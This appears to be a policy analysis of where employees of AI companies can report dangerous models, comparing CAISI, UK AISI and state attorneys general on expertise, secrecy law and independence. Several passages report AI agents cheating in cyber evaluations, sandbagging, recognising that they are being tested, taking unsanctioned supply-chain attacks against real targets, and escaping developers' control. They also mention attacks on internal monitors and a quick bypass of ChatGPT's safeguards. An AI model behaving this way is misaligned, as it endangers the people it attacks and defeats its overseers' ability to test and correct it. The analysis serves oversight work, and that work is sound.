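A lawyer might read the report as an accusation of fraud. Someone who has run evaluations would first ask how much computing power the testers let the model use on each attempt. Testers normally set a limit because long runs are expensive. In 2026, UK AISI showed that raising these limits changes how capable a model appears and how difficult a task it can solve. The employee's claim is therefore plausible even if nobody at the company meant to mislead anyone.

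The longer run could also be the misleading one. UK AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If the employee's model completed the attack by finding a file containing the answers, the company had a good reason to leave that run out.

An evaluator would want the full log of what the model did, as well as its score. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of AI agents, makes this point in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. In his example, an agent books the correct flight but makes a serious mistake along the way, which a tester who checks only the booking will miss. According to the AP report, there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, so two competent offices could examine the same log and disagree.

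### Is the evidence authentic?

A log is easy to forge, and an honest employee may have copied only part of one. Specialists can check whether the log's dates, formatting and internal references are consistent, and they can learn more by comparing it with the company's copy.

Attorneys general have an advantage because they can subpoena that copy. They are also used to handling digital evidence. California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, has a cybercrime section in its criminal division, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for 5 March. Staff at CAISI or UK AISI can examine the employee's file closely, but if the company declines to show them its own copy, they may have to leave the question unresolved and move on to testing the model.

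Sometimes the company's records settle the technical question too. OpenAI admitted in response to subpoenas from California's lawyers that it had lost control of its agents, so the lawyers did not need engineers to prove it.

### Repeating the test

UK AISI already has much of the equipment for testing the employee's claim. In 2026 its staff ran seven language models on two custom-built cyber ranges, which are mock networks for practising attacks, and measured how well the models carried out long sequences of steps. They could run the company's model on the same ranges, first with the company's computing limit and then with a much higher one. If the model completed the attack only with the higher limit, the employee would be right that the company's test understated the danger.

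A test's result depends on which version of the model the testers have. The version on sale has safeguards that may make it refuse the task. A refusal shows that the safeguards worked that time, but not what the model could do if someone got around them. To measure the underlying capability, testers need the developer to switch the safeguards off, or time to defeat them.

A model can also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, UK AISI published a study comparing ten ways to detect it. Sandbagging is a bigger problem if a model can tell that it is in a government test. In April 2026, the institute reported that an agent running in a sandbox on its research platform had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was, despite the staff's initial countermeasures. A poor score on such a test would therefore not prove the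 employee wrong.

Repeating a test to check a technical claim can be dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents under test at UK AISI took what the institute called "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. One of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims by tampering with software or services they rely on. UK AISI disclosed the incident and announced security changes on 1 October, but said more work remained. If a specialist institute can lose control of a test, an attorney general should be wary of asking a professor to run one on a university network.

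### How severe is the danger?

A model that completes a simulated attack may still fail against a real company whose staff are watching for intruders. Judging whether it would succeed requires people who defend networks for a living. UK AISI can ask the National Cyber Security Centre, which it already works with. Assessing a warning about biological weapons would require different experts, and few offices employ both.

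Severity also depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere. In mid-2026 UK AISI found that recent leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, roughly matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. So if the employee's model is closed and nothing else can match it, officials may have about half a year to prepare before a similar capability becomes freely available. If an open model can already do the same thing, blocking one company's release would achieve much less.

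Even good experts may be unable to give the kind of number a statute requires. The Institute for Law & AI points out that AI risks are new and probabilistic, which makes it extremely difficult to say how much harm one of them could cause. SB 53 nevertheless defines catastrophic risk by numbers of casualties and dollars of damage.

### UK AISI's capacity

The UK's AI Security Institute is much better equipped for this work than the other recipients. It has more than 100 technical staff, compared with 36 people in the EU AI Office's evaluation unit, and £66 million a year. It also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion, which would let its staff repeat an expensive test many times, with different limits and instructions, instead of relying on a single run.

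UK AISI used this capacity in an evaluation published on 28 September, which placed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations and recorded how often it carried out supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. An outside expert working for an attorney general could not have repeated this test without OpenAI's help or a court order.

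The comparison between the two models is more informative than either percentage alone, because a simulation can show that one model does something considerably more often than another under the same conditions, but not how often Astra would attack a real supplier. An employee's report that safety had got worse from one version to the next is the kind of claim UK AISI can check.

The institute's staff have also run attacks on the internal monitors that frontier AI companies use to watch their own models, and published early findings in July. That experience would help them judge reports like those from OpenAI's dismissed researchers, who feared that the company was losing the ability to follow its models' reasoning.

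Money does not solve all of UK AISI's staffing problems. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser there, told GovInsider in *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that pay, rigid promotion structures and slow security clearance make it harder for the British government to use technical experts. Standardised interview panels can also miss people with unusual specialist skills. UK AISI has avoided some of these problems through a pilot scheme that lets it hire faster. Wallich also says evaluations still tend to lag behind model releases, so even a well-staffed institute could confirm an employee's warning too late.

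### CAISI's capacity

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, the Associated Press reported on 8 November. The report calls it "tiny" and mentions departures but gives no headcount. If each technical employee cost $200,000 a year including overheads, the entire budget would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing.

CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 it got a new director, who left within days. His successor resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director since then. An employee who arranged in the spring to speak to the person in charge might have had to start again by the autumn.

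In July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that its cyber capabilities trailed those of the leading closed American models. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The joint assessment suggests that CAISI could still do a serious evaluation that summer, at least with a well-funded partner and a model that anyone could download.

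CAISI may be doing good work that it does not publish. But without published methods and results, an employee has little basis for judging whether CAISI's staff could understand a complicated report, and outside experts cannot correct the staff's mistakes. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

### Technologists in attorneys general's offices

California's Department of Justice is very large but has very little capacity devoted to frontier AI. The governor's budget for 2026–27 gives it 6,093 positions and $1.3 billion. For SB 53, the budget proposes eight new positions and $2.2 million, according to the California State Assembly's *Hearing Agenda* (2026). The eight people would review whistleblowers' complaints, prepare the annual summary for the legislature, and enforce the act. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review proposed approving the request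 in its agenda for 28 May, as did the California State Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan*. The same proposals would give the Office of Emergency Services two positions and $618,000 for its duties under the act.

The hearing agenda does not specify how many of the attorney general's eight new staff would be technologists. There may be none, because the department said it would need external consultants "with deep technical expertise" and estimated their cost at $250,000. In a separate request, to enforce warning labels on social media, the department expected to pay computer scientists $500 to $1,000 an hour, or more. At those rates, $250,000 would buy 250 to 500 hours, or roughly six to twelve weeks of full-time work for one person. That may be enough to assess one or two complicated reports, but not to build a cyber range.

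The department acknowledged this weakness when it requested money to enforce a different law, on labelling AI-generated content. It said it lacked the legal and technical resources to investigate deceptive AI practices at the scale required. Finding out whether a model can break into a network is much harder than detecting a missing label.

In 2025 the legislature considered a more ambitious plan, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 69, which would have required the attorney general to designate an AI team and recruit or train technical specialists. McNerney argued that state institutions "lack the capacity and expertise" to understand AI fully, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 69* (2025). The bill passed the Senate 35–0, and nobody registered opposition with the committee.

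The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025) reports that the department expected the plan to require 28 positions and $7 million a year, more than three times the later request for SB 53. Even then, the department planned to pay outside consultants to advise and train its AI staff. The bill stalled in committee on 29 August 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 69*.

Senior officials' attention has since grown faster than technical staffing. In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said of his office's scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic, "This is all hands on deck" (Cheng, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*). He can reassign lawyers to the subject, but that doesn't give them the skills of evaluation engineers.

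New York's attorney general has a Bureau of Internet and Technology and employs data scientists who analyse evidence for the office's cases. The AI enforcement unit that Attorney General James announced in November could draw on the bureau and the data scientists. A data scientist would probably understand a test log sooner than most lawyers, but may never have tried to draw out a model's hidden skills. If James wants the unit to assess warnings as well as enforce the RAISE Act, she will need to hire someone with that experience.

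### Can attorneys general hire the expertise?

State attorneys general have spent decades on cases that depended on technical evidence, and they have usually paid for the expertise they lacked. Few of the lawyers who took on Volkswagen, for example, were automotive engineers. Attorneys general can probably pay for expertise in AI too.

Earlier cases support this only partly, because others had often already done the most urgent technical work. In 2014, engineers at West Virginia University reported that some Volkswagen diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in official tests. California's air regulator then ran its own tests. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software detected the official tests and reduced emissions during them, and by mid-2016 it had settled with more than 40 states. The attorneys general used the findings effectively, but they could rely on a technical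 regulator and an independent laboratory.

The multistate privacy case over Google's location tracking followed a similar pattern. In 2018 the Associated Press reported that Google stored people's movements even after they turned off a setting called Location History, and computer scientists at Princeton confirmed the finding at its request. Forty attorneys general settled with Google in November 2022, more than four years later. Anyone with a phone could repeat the basic test, but people outside an AI company may be unable to examine what an employee reports about an unreleased model.

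The opioid case was different again, because death records already showed the harm. Experts helped Oklahoma explain to a judge how the drug companies' marketing had contributed to it and what treating addiction would cost. The state sued in 2017 and went to trial in 2019. About two years is reasonable for establishing responsibility for past harm, but far too long for deciding whether to delay a product launch planned for the following week.

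These cases suggest that attorneys general can manage experts and persuade courts with the experts' findings. They are weaker evidence that an attorney general's office could assess a new warning about a hidden danger without help from a technical body. The objection that attorneys general lack expertise is therefore much stronger for early warnings than for lawsuits over past attacks, such as Bonta's.

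### The first few days after a report

An expert witness reads the company's documents, runs tests, writes a report, and answers the other side's questions under oath. This can take months, but the delay gives the company's own experts a chance to find mistakes before a judge relies on the conclusion.

If the employee says the model will go on sale on Friday, the office needs someone to read the evidence the same afternoon. That person has to judge whether the technical claim is plausible, but does not have to prove it. They also need to find out which version of the model the claim concerns, and ask whether the danger exists now or only if the company releases the model. They have to know what to request from the company before somebody deletes it.

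An attorney general who starts looking for a suitable technical expert on the day the report arrives will probably lose several days to finding one, agreeing a contract, and checking for conflicts of interest. The conflict check could be difficult because many of the best-qualified people work for AI companies, own shares in them, or receive research money from them.

Attorneys general should choose experts in advance and pay some to be on call. Part of California's proposed $250,000 could cover this, and states could share a group of experts, as they already share the work of large investigations. Bonta's office could also ask CAISI for help, which would work better if the two had already agreed whom to call and how to send the evidence.

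UK AISI can work quickly when it already has the model. For example, its team got past ChatGPT's safeguards within hours. Confirming that the employee's model can carry out a long attack would take longer, but the staff could at least tell ministers the same day whether the report was credible.

### Deciding whether the company broke a rule

UK AISI's testers could establish that a longer run produces a different result from the one the company published, but not what managers knew when they approved the publication. To overcome SB 53's good-faith defence, the attorney general would want emails, meeting notes and testimony. The attorney general could also have a case, even without proving that anybody lied, if the company promised in its safety framework to run tests with a certain amount of computing power and then used less.

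The legal definitions also contain technical distinctions that an evaluator might overlook. The Institute for Law & AI explains that SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. An attack that a person directs the model to carry out does not count, however much damage it could do. For biological and chemical weapons, expert-level help from a model can count, but the law excludes information that is already public. An evaluator would therefore have to compare the model's answers with what someone could find without it.

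For this reason, a lawyer should talk to the testers before they design the test. In the cyberattack example, the testers would have to find out whether the model can complete the attack by itself. If a person guided the model through every run, the test might prove that the model was dangerous without showing that the danger fell within SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

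## Who may hold classified or hazardous material?

An employee who reports a danger usually has supporting documents, and sending some of them to the wrong office can be a crime. Classified information is information that the government owns or controls and that officials have decided to keep secret. Restricted Data is a category of nuclear information in American law that can be secret even if no official has ever looked at it. Hazardous information is unclassified but could help someone cause serious harm. A trade secret is valuable to a company because its competitors don't know it.

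One file can contain more than one kind of sensitive material. For example, a log of a model answering questions about a pathogen may be both hazardous and a trade secret. The table gives the US rules.

| Material | Who may receive it | Main risk of choosing the wrong office |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information | People with the right clearance and a need to know | Prosecution and loss of clearance |
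| Restricted Data | People with a clearance for it and a need to know | Prosecution, even if the document has no secrecy marking |
| Hazardous information | Usually anyone | Dangerous information spreads |
| Trade secrets | An official or a lawyer, in confidence, to report a suspected violation of law | A lawsuit by the company |

### Classified information in the United States

Most of what employees of AI companies know is not classified. The White House's *Executive Order 13549* (2010), which governs how classified information is shared with state officials, covers information that the US government owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it. If a company's own test shows that its model can break into secure networks, the result is normally unclassified.

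A company and the government may both test the same model's hacking abilities, and the government's result may well be classified. The June 2026 executive order, published in the Federal Register, lets officials share their classified assessments with developers, so a company's safety researcher may know both results. In a report to an attorney general, the researcher should use the company's result and leave out the government's.

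Anyone who receives classified information must have a clearance at the right level, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know that information. Under the Espionage Act, a person who deliberately gives national defence information to someone not entitled to it can go to prison for up to ten years. The act has no exception for people who want to warn the public.

SB 53 does not override these rules, because it gives way to federal law and to any contract between a developer and a federal body that strictly conflicts with it. The secrecy terms of a defence contract could therefore defeat a researcher's right to report to California's attorney general. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover a warning about how the military lawfully uses a model. The inspector general of the agency that awarded the contract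 is usually a better recipient for such a report, because this internal watchdog's office can use cleared staff.

### Clearances for state officials

A state attorney general cannot grant clearances. Under the 2010 order, a federal agency must sponsor each state official and decide whether that person is eligible. The clearance is normally no higher than Secret, the level below Top Secret, but the agency can make an exception for someone with a "demonstrated and foreseeable need" for a higher one.

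Governors can get access to classified information without a background investigation if they sign a non-disclosure agreement and nothing disqualifies them. Attorneys general have no such exemption, and governors cannot pass their access on to them.

Under the order, a state attorney general's office can store Secret material only after signing a security agreement with the federal government, and only on premises that federal officials have inspected and accredited. Anything classified above Secret has to stay at a site that a federal agency runs.

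Attorneys general and state law enforcement staff are eligible for clearances, and some state investigators hold them for joint work with the FBI on terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security tracks who has one, but attorneys general do not usually publish the number in their own offices. An employee therefore cannot assume that whoever answers California's whistleblower hotline has a clearance, let alone permission to see a particular document. If lives are in imminent danger, the head of a federal agency can authorise disclosure to someone without a clearance, but the employee cannot make that decision.

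A clearance also has a drawback for an office whose main power is to sue in open court. Officials can learn things in a classified briefing that they are not allowed to repeat, and the Federation of American Scientists' *New Order on State, Local Access to Classified Info* calls access under the order a "mixed blessing" that some qualified people may prefer to forgo. If a federal briefing convinced Bonta's lawyers that a model was dangerous, they could not use the briefing in a complaint and would have to prove the danger with unclassified evidence, such as a test result from an employee.

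### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material used in them, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. People often call such information "born secret" because it is secret without an official having to classify it.

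An AI model might produce information about nuclear weapon design that no official has reviewed. Read literally, the Atomic Energy Act would make that information Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that reading. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author said he had based on public sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no appeal court decided whether the Act's rule was constitutional.

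An employee who is unsure whether a model's answer contains Restricted Data shouldn't email it to a state office to find out. Someone who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help another country can face up to ten years in prison. A state official with an ordinary clearance may not be allowed to receive it, because the 2010 order leaves the Energy Department's powers over nuclear information unchanged. The employee can instead tell the Energy Department that a model may be producing nuclear weapons information, without repeating any of it, and ask for a cleared contact.

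### CAISI's work with security agencies

CAISI has much closer links to the people who handle such material. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with the Commerce Department divides AI model testing between them. The Energy Department leads both classified and unclassified evaluations of nuclear and radiological threats. Commerce leads unclassified evaluations of other threats, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Energy Department can also run classified tests for chemical and biological threats and share the results with Commerce staff who have clearances and a need to know.

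The two departments signed the memorandum before CAISI took its present name. The memorandum is not legally binding and is due to expire in August 2029. Either department can leave it with 30 days' notice.

CAISI also chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force. Slides from NIST (2026) list the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security among its members. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST. One of the task force's aims is to pass findings to national security agencies, so an employee's report to CAISI could reach intelligence officials whom the employee would not know how to contact.

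CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. If CAISI has such a version, its staff may be able to reproduce a dangerous answer without the employee having to send it.

This does not mean that every member of CAISI's staff has a clearance. CAISI's place in classified work also became less certain around the time of the June order. While the administration was completing the order, White House officials told CAISI to remove the announcement of those three agreements. In June, officials told it to stop publishing model assessments while they implemented the order. The section on AI threats in a national security memo left CAISI out, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins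 In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA helps set the June order's classified standard and also decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for funding. Without such a check, an employee whose warning goes into a classified assessment may never learn whether the government understood it.

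### Hazardous information

No government office decides who may read hazardous information. An employee can usually send a model's dangerous answers to an attorney general without breaking a secrecy law, so it is easy to send them carelessly. Emailing them as an attachment leaves copies in two mailboxes and their backups. A clerk who doesn't recognise the contents may file the email with ordinary consumer complaints or forward it to a dozen colleagues.

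Other laws can still apply. American export controls require a licence to send certain technical data abroad, so an employee in San Francisco should take legal advice before sending detailed chemical or biological information to London or Brussels. In Britain, the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to keep, without a reasonable excuse, a record likely to be useful to a terrorist. Reporting the danger to the government ought to count as a reasonable excuse, but keeping a copy at home for months would be harder to justify.

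The weights of a dangerous model are the worst thing to attach to a disclosure, because anyone who obtains them can try to remove the model's safeguards. An official who wants to test the model can ask the company for access, so an employee should have no reason to take the weights.

### Trade secrets

Almost any detailed report about a frontier model contains trade secrets, such as how the company trained the model or monitors its agents. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), which Congress added in 2016, a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, is immune from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law. The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

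The drafters of the trade-secret immunity wanted to stop employers from bullying whistleblowers with the threat of a lawsuit, according to the law firm Troutman. In 2018 a federal judge in Pennsylvania threw out trade-secret claims because of the immunity, apparently for the first time, the legal blog Trading Secrets reported. That case concerned disclosures to a lawyer. Wallerstein and Stabile's *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation* describes a ruling that also applied the immunity to a state-law claim.

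Before 2016, the law's exception for reports to government covered only reports to bodies with lawful authority over the suspected violation. Congress dropped that condition, so an employee who suspects a crime can now rely on the immunity when reporting it to CAISI, even though CAISI has no enforcement power.

The immunity does not cover a warning about conduct that the employee believes is lawful. If the billing engineer who found the nerve-agent test report sends it to the attorney general without suspecting a breach of the law, the company could dismiss the engineer and sue over the trade secrets in the report. A safety researcher is in a better position, because SB 53 forbids retaliation for warnings of catastrophic risk, and a punitive lawsuit might count as retaliation. But SB 53 does not mention trade-secret claims, and the company could bring one under federal law.

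An employee who suspects a violation should say so and name the rule. The suspicion does not have to prove correct. For instance, if a company's staff skipped a test that its published framework requires, the report can cite SB 53's duty to follow the framework.

The immunity also does not protect someone who broke into files they had no right to open. It does not mention breach of contract, so a company might still try to sue over a non-disclosure agreement. It covers disclosures to American officials but not foreign ones, so a San Francisco employee who sends trade secrets directly to UK AISI or the EU AI Office cannot rely on it. The employee can still show the same documents in confidence to a lawyer to investigate a suspected violation.

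Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors, or refer to a policy that explains it. An employer that does neither cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from the employee or contractor under the federal trade-secret statute.

### The United Kingdom

Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, civil servants and government contractors commit an offence if they make an unauthorised and damaging disclosure about defence or certain other protected subjects. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. In the 2002 case of the former MI5 officer David Shayler, the House of Lords held that the act provides no public-interest defence.

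A Google DeepMind researcher who tests a model under a contract with the Ministry of Defence could count as a government contractor. The researcher would then need to stay within the official authorisation for that work, and a private message to UK AISI might fall outside it. But the act allows someone who is neither a civil servant nor a government contractor to give protected information they hold to a civil servant for the purposes of that civil servant's job. UK AISI's staff are civil servants, so the institute could be a lawful recipient if the information concerned its work.

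A researcher who makes a mistake could also lose their employment claim. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a disclosure loses whistleblower protection if the person commits an offence by making it. An accurate warning about a lethal danger can therefore lose protection if one secret document is attached. A worker whose warning involves secret material should first ask the department responsible for that material which cleared official can receive the report.

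UK AISI clears its staff to different levels. In its job advertisements, it has required a baseline background check, strongly preferred people eligible for a counter-terrorist check, and said that some posts need higher clearance. Regular access to Secret material normally requires a fuller check. The institute's partners in defence and cybersecurity can handle material that its own staff may not read.

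Trade secrets are less of an obstacle in Britain than in California. The Employment Rights Act voids a confidentiality agreement insofar as it would prevent a protected disclosure, and a warning about a danger can be protected even if the danger is lawful.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive leaves the protection of classified information to other EU and national laws. A contractor who sends a French defence document to the AI Office could still face prosecution in France, even if the document revealed a breach of the AI Act.

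A 2015 decision sets out the European Commission's rules for EU classified information, which has four levels, from Restricted to Top Secret. Commission staff must have a need to know and a security briefing to access information at any level, and a security clearance for the top three. These rules do not make a public whistleblowing website a suitable place to upload classified documents. An employee could use the AI Office's anonymous inbox to say that such a document exists and ask how to proceed.

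The directive is more permissive than American law about disclosing trade secrets. It treats disclosure as lawful if the person meets its conditions and has reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the secret is necessary to reveal a breach. Breaches of the AI Act count, such as a failure to reduce a systemic risk, so an employee in Dublin could rely on the directive in some cases where an employee in San Francisco would have no immunity.

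Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the act to protect trade secrets, source code, classified information and national security interests. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only where necessary and only under a confidentiality agreement.

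### Public-records requests and lawsuits

A journalist or competitor may later ask for a copy of a report. SB 53 exempts reports from covered employees from the California Public Records Act because the Legislature found that they might contain information that could threaten public safety. This exemption would not cover the billing engineer's report, but the Act separately exempts complaints to the attorney general and the office's investigation files.

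If the attorney general forwards a report to CAISI, CAISI's copy falls under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which exempts classified information, trade secrets and material that would unduly invade someone's privacy. The act has no general exemption for dangerous information, so CAISI would have to find another ground for withholding a hazardous answer. New York's law, by contrast, lets agencies withhold records that could endanger someone's life or safety.

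The 2010 order covers information that federal agencies give to state offices. That information stays under federal control, and state disclosure laws do not apply to it.

Documents exempt from public-records law can still be disclosed in a lawsuit. During discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so OpenAI can ask for evidence behind Bonta's complaint. A judge can restrict who reads sensitive documents and keep them out of the public file. California law also lets the attorney general refuse to identify someone who reported a violation of the law in confidence, unless the judge decides that fairness requires naming them. This protection may be harder to get for someone who reported a danger that broke no law.

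### Describing a danger without attaching it

An employee can usually make a first report without sending dangerous material. A useful report includes the model and version, the test and its date, the general kind of danger, and the safeguards in use. It also covers who saw the result, what they decided, and where the company keeps the record. It leaves out the prompts, the model's answers, any working attack code, and the weights.

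For example, a researcher could write that an internal test in March rated a model's help with biological weapons above the company's limit, and that managers approved the release two days later. Nobody could use that sentence to make a weapon. An attorney general could use it to subpoena the test record and the managers' emails, and the EU AI Office could demand the test result. CAISI or UK AISI could ask the company for the relevant version of the model and design its own test.

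The researcher can also include a cryptographic hash of the record, a short string of characters calculated from the file that does not reveal its dangerous contents. If the company later hands over its copy, a specialist can recalculate the hash, and any change to the file will produce a different string. A match proves only that the two files are identical. The hashes may also differ because an honest company saved the record in another format.

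Assessors sometimes need the material itself. A jailbreak may work only with exact wording, and a chemist cannot judge from a summary by someone untrained in chemistry whether a model's answer is correct. The recipient should then say who will read the material and how to send it, or get it directly from the company. The chemist can tell the lawyers whether the answer is accurate and goes beyond public sources without showing it to them.

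Officials can easily dismiss a description, especially if they receive many vague warnings. Precise dates, file names and job titles make it more credible, but they also help the company work out who wrote it. The company might delete the record before anyone asks for it, so an attorney general who takes the report seriously should quickly send the company a letter telling it to preserve its documents.

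Even a description of classified information or Restricted Data can reveal a secret, because the fact that an agency tested a particular model may itself be classified. In the first message, the person making the disclosure should therefore say only that the concern involves classified material and ask to speak to someone with a security clearance.

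## How independent is each recipient?

A recipient needs three kinds of independence. The companies it judges should not control something it needs, such as access to their models or money for an election campaign. The government should not be able to suppress a report or exploit it for another purpose. And the recipient should have no stake in what it finds. For instance, an institute that tested a model and found nothing wrong may not welcome an insider's evidence that it missed something.

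### CAISI

No statute fixes CAISI's duties or protects its director, so the White House can reorganise it at will. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which links the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that some officials thought the same.

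That month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI, according to a report that CNA cites. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, lasted three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, and the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. A department official claimed that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but no appointment was publicly known by early December.

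#### The halt in publications

In June, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the executive order on testing. NIST still released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July, and CAISI and UK AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3 six days later. CAISI has also issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. But Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained in a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August that CAISI was no longer publishing results on models' ability to manipulate their outputs.

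Both July assessments concern Chinese models. An administration that wants American companies to stay ahead of China has little reason to hide the weaknesses of Chinese models, so these releases are poor evidence that CAISI could publish a damaging finding about OpenAI or xAI.

Findings can also stall without any order from the White House. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, within a week of its release, but that the results then languished inside the government.

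#### The new name and the move to the White House

In September President Trump directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* in Tom's Hardware. CAISI's name then changed too. The change need not affect how engineers test a model, but researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for AI that outperforms people at every task. The government's testers now have to describe models with a term that their measurements may not support.

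The three senior officials whom the administration planned to transfer in October were to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. Because an informal arrangement has no published terms, an employee who takes a warning to one of CAISI's testers cannot know whether political appointees will read it.

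The administration has also resisted questions about its testing plans. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit. The administration had reached an agreement with the group in September, after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

#### Is closeness to the president a weakness?

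Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House will alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. The leaders of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force include the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, thinks that by appointing them, Trump is framing model safety as a matter of national security, to be settled in secret, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the force has no statutory authority, so its influence depends on the president's support.

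Others argue that moving closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Events earlier in 2026 lend this some support. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the outcome. Senior officials and business leaders close to the president had more influence. CAISI might have had more if its managers had worked alongside those officials.

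So far there is little sign of the benefits. Seven months after Lutnick's invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross, CAISI still had a small budget and no permanent director, and it was publishing less than before. Greater influence would also help an employee only if the White House wanted to act on that employee's report. Given the administration's feud with Anthropic, officials could plausibly seize on a complaint about that company while leaving a similar complaint about a company they favour to wait.

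#### CAISI and the companies

CAISI's mission includes helping the companies whose models it tests. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's promise that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to another department because Commerce's main purpose is to promote economic growth.

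The companies can also choose other testers. Anthropic and OpenAI promote the work of private evaluators and can limit those evaluators' access. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies do their own evaluations or hire outsiders. If CAISI pursued an insider's report too hard, a developer could turn to a private evaluator and still claim to welcome scrutiny.

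OpenAI has lobbied the administration to preserve CAISI and give it more resources. It may well value the testing, and it may also prefer CAISI to the security agencies, which could slow down a release. OpenAI is one of the companies most likely to be the subject of a disclosure and one of CAISI's most powerful defenders, so staff who are worried about the centre's survival would have a reason to hesitate before accusing the company.

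Congress could reduce some of these pressures. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in June, would write CAISI's role into law and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer argues that this would help insulate CAISI from politics. A statute describing CAISI's duties would not stop the president from replacing its director, so Congress would also need to give the director a fixed term. Ideally, Congress would also require CAISI to publish its findings.

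### UK AISI

UK AISI has been able to publish findings that developers are unlikely to have welcomed, such as its September results on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. UK AISI's directors were also able to send the prime minister a blunt warning in November. This record is better evidence of independence than the institute's formal structure, but as far as is publicly known, none of these findings began with an employee accusing a company.

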